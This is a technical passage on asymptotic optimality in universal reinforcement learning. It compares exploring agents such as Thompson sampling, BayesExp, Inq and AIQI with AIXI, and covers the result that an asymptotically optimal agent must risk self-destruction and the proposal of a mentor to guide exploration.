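Suppose the action *up* always gives a reward of 1/2 and *down* always gives 0. Taking *down* for long enough to use up a quarter of the remaining discount weight (29 steps in a row with γ = 0.99) lowers the value by at least 1/8, so a strongly optimal policy can do this only finitely often. Let T be a step after the last such stretch. Now change the environment so that completing such a stretch after step T makes every later *down* give a reward of 1. The policy never completes one, so from any step after T its value is at most 1/2, while taking *down* from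 then on has a value of at least 3/4, a gap of at least 1/4.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) states explicitly that this theorem covers only deterministic policies. Randomness helps because the value of a policy is an average over the agent's future random choices. A one-in-a-million chance of starting an experiment lowers the value by at most a millionth. If the agent experiments with probability 1/t at step t, this loss goes to zero, yet the agent still experiments infinitely often, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯ grows without limit.

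A computable deterministic policy can't even be weakly optimal. An environment can run a copy of the policy and give a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy is about to choose. The policy then gets no reward, while another policy could get 1 at every step. This trick doesn't work against AIXI, because an environment that had to run AIXI would not be computable. Lattimore and Hutter think that the world is not generally adversarial in this way, but they note that an environment containing another learning agent could lead to an arms race in complexity.

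A growing horizon can make matters worse in general environments, where the necessary experiments may grow too. It helped in ergodic Markov decision processes because experiments of a fixed length took up a shrinking share of the horizon. Under the discount weights 1/(k(k+1)), Lattimore and Hutter let *up* give a reward of 1/2 and *down* a reward of 1/4, and they hide a reward of 1 that the agent unlocks only by taking *down* from some step t to step 2t. If the agent does this infinitely often, each experiment takes up half of its steps so far and pushes its average gap from the optimal value above 1/64. If it eventually stops, it misses the reward whenever the reward becomes available after its last attempt. No deterministic policy is therefore even weakly optimal with this discount function.

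### Agents that keep exploring

Under geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter found a weakly asymptotically optimal policy for computable deterministic environments. The policy goes through a fixed list of these environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits the history. At each step n, it also has a 1/n probability of starting a burst of about log n random actions. Over the first million steps, this comes to about 14 bursts and roughly 100 random actions in total.

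The bursts have to grow because a reward may lie behind a long sequence of actions. Under geometric discounting, only a fixed number of steps, h, matters much. With two actions to choose from, each burst longer than h has a chance of about 2^(−h) of following the best sequence. That chance never shrinks, so one burst eventually succeeds, and if the agent's current model predicted something worse, the result shows that the model is wrong. But with γ = 0.99 and the earlier horizon of 459 steps, the bursts don't reach that length until about step 10^199.

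*BayesExp*, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2014, explores less blindly. It normally acts as AIXI would, but it also calculates its *expected information gain*, how far it expects its beliefs to shift if it follows the most informative plan. When this exceeds a threshold that falls over time, BayesExp follows that plan for a whole effective horizon. In the example of the impatient agent that never touched lever B, one pull of B would bring 0.72 bits of information on average. Pulling A leaves this number unchanged while the threshold keeps falling, so BayesExp eventually tries B. With a suitable prior, there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so exploration becomes rarer.

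An agent using *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for much simpler problems, draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts as if that environment were the true one for a whole effective horizon, and then draws again. In Orseau's environment ν, AIXI stays put because ν seems too unlikely to be worth checking. But the weight of ν never falls below its starting value when ν is the true environment, so an agent using Thompson sampling is certain to draw ν eventually and find the reward of 1.

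Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is *asymptotically optimal in mean*, which means that the gap at step t, averaged over all possible runs, tends to zero. The agent can still make bad mistakes, as long as they become ever less probable. This property neither implies weak optimality nor follows from it. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal, though later papers often say it is.

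They also showed that it is not strongly optimal, because it commits for too long. In their counterexample, the agent can stay with a reward of 1/2 or take two steps with no reward to check for something better. It checks infinitely often, and halfway through each check it continues even though turning back would be better. With γ = 0.9, this creates a gap of at least 0.045 each time.

*Inq* (for "inquisitive"), the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019), avoids such commitments. It considers informative expeditions of every length. At each step it follows an expedition of m steps with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, but never above 1/(m²(m+1)). To complete the expedition, it must make the same random choice m times. For ten steps the limit is 1/1100 at each step, so the chance of completing the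 expedition this way is at most about 4 × 10^(−31). At any moment Inq is therefore likely to return to earning reward, which keeps its value high. As less remains to be learned, its exploration probability goes to zero, and its predictions become accurate for every plan of a fixed length.

All these agents build models of their environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced *AIQI*, which instead directly predicts the discounted reward that will follow each action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction but acts at random with a small constant probability. Because this exploration never fades, AIQI stays slightly below the optimum, but the designer can limit the gap in advance. For a gap of at most 0.1 with γ = 0.99, the proof allows one random choice in 10,000 steps on average.

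AIQI's guarantee requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that at least one of the predictors it considers must correctly predict the rewards that follow AIQI's actions. Those rewards depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on its predictors, so the requirement is circular. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

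| Agent | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's bursts | Weak optimality | Deterministic environments, geometric discounting |
| BayesExp | Weak optimality | Horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | Optimality in mean | No condition on the horizon |
| Inq | Strong optimality | Horizon stays bounded |
| AIQI | Gap eventually at most a chosen ε | Grain of truth, discounting at least as steep as geometric |

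Inq needs a bounded horizon because it learns to predict the next k steps for any fixed k, which isn't enough if the number of steps that matter keeps growing. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. They also note that no computable policy, even a random one, can be strongly optimal in all of them.

These guarantees barely constrain an agent's early steps. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter tested simplified versions of several agents in a 10 × 10 maze, averaging over 50 runs. A hidden dispenser gave 100 points with probability 0.75 at each visit, and each step onto an empty tile lost the agent one point. The AIXI version, which planned six steps ahead, effectively stopped exploring at about step 150, yet it still outperformed Thompson sampling.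 Thompson sampling would settle on one possible location for the dispenser, and if that was more than six steps away, the reward was beyond its planning range. In a 20 × 20 maze, the AIXI version settled for a poor dispenser without finding a better one, much as the good enough effect would suggest. Cohen and colleagues later found that Inq performed about as well as BayesExp in mazes of both sizes, and better than Thompson sampling in the larger one.

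### The price of trying everything

The two-button example showed that an agent in a trap can still count as asymptotically optimal. This matters because an asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything, including things that may destroy it, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

Suppose the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings nearly perfect rewards forever. A strongly optimal agent must then carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. If it carried out some plan in such a situation exactly 100 times and never again, there would be another computable environment that looks the same until the 101st attempt but gives a reward of 1 forever after it. The agent would never make that attempt, so in this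 environment it would stay below the best achievable value and would not be strongly optimal. Orseau used the same kind of hidden reward to show that AIXI explores too little.

If a plan has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.00004. In the long run, the agent is either destroyed or loses every recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer harm itself. Weak optimality offers little protection, because the same result holds if the dangerous opportunity comes up in a positive share of all steps.

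Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in this sense, whether or not there is a heaven. AIQI is not exactly optimal, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but its constant random exploration has the same effect because it gives every k-step plan a fixed positive chance of being carried out next.

### Which standard suits an ideal agent?

Given this result, Cohen and colleagues think that AIXI's decision to stop exploring "seems like reasonable behavior". They illustrate it with a Bayesian agent that can choose a safe action, which always gives a reward of 1/2, or a risky one, which gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action giving 0 forever. With γ = 0.9, trying the risky action once at the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If an attempt at step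 100 fails, the probability that the action will always give 0 rises to 102/103, and another attempt has an expected value of at most about 0.455. The agent then stays with the safe action, although it still assigns a probability of about 1% to missing out on a better reward.

An ideal agent may be better judged by Bayes-optimality than by asymptotic optimality, which takes no account of probability. Under asymptotic optimality, an environment in which the thousandth jump off a cliff brings endless reward counts as much as one in which it doesn't, so the agent must jump again however much evidence it has against doing so. One of the three authors remembers wondering as a child whether people could fly if they jumped from high enough, and being bothered that there was no safe way to find out. A Bayes-optimal agent with a sensible prior would not jump to find out.

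Exploration can also be wasteful where it isn't dangerous. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one lever is known to give a reward of 0.999, one of 1,000 others gives 1, and the rest give 0. Thompson sampling tries about 500 of the others on average before it finds the best one. It then gains 0.001 per step over the known lever, so it needs at least half a million steps to make up for the loss. A Bayes-optimal agent with ordinary discounting just pulls the known lever.

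The Bayesian case is weak because it relies on a "sensible prior". Under a dogmatic prior, an agent that does nothing for fear of hell can also be Bayes-optimal, so Bayes-optimality alone does not distinguish caution from superstition, while asymptotic optimality does. Thompson sampling will eventually depart from the policy that any dogmatic prior favors, because it keeps drawing the true environment, however little weight that environment had at the start.

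This guarantee is valuable where an agent can repair its mistakes. Leike and colleagues call an environment *recoverable* if an agent that switches to the best policy late enough loses almost no value compared with one that followed it from the start. They proved that in such environments, an agent that is optimal in mean has *sublinear regret*, provided that its discount weights decrease steadily and its horizon grows more slowly than its age. Sublinear regret means that the total reward the agent has lost since the first step, including through early mistakes, becomes a vanishing fraction of its age.

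Orseau's environment ν is recoverable, because after t_0 exploring gives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the agent did before. In this environment, Thompson sampling's average loss per step goes to zero, while AIXI loses 1/2 at every step forever. AIXI's caution may be justified from its own point of view, since it cannot rule out traps, but ν has no traps for it to avoid.

The regret result also works best with a growing horizon. Under geometric discounting, it requires an environment where the agent can recover ever faster as time passes, which is impossible in many ordinary environments with finitely many states. Inq's stronger guarantee is hard to combine with the regret result because Inq's proof needs a bounded horizon.

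Neither standard specifies how an agent can learn safely about a dangerous world. Cohen and colleagues propose leaving the exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert or a program that people already trust. Their agent, *Mentee*, is more likely to let the mentor choose an action when it expects to learn more from the result. If its horizon is bounded, its value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. This guarantee is weak if the mentor is poor, and the exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices. A mentor could also help a Bayes-optimal agent by showing it the results of actions that it would not risk itself.

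Recent papers that call AIXI optimal, such as *From AGI to ASI*, generally mean it in the Bayesian sense. Kim and Lee count AIXI among the "established optimal agents" and define it as Bayes-optimal for its prior. They add that, like every deterministic policy, it fails the strong test at any tolerance below 1/4. Positive prior weight on the true environment does not guarantee that AIXI will eventually act optimally there, and Orseau's ν is a counterexample.
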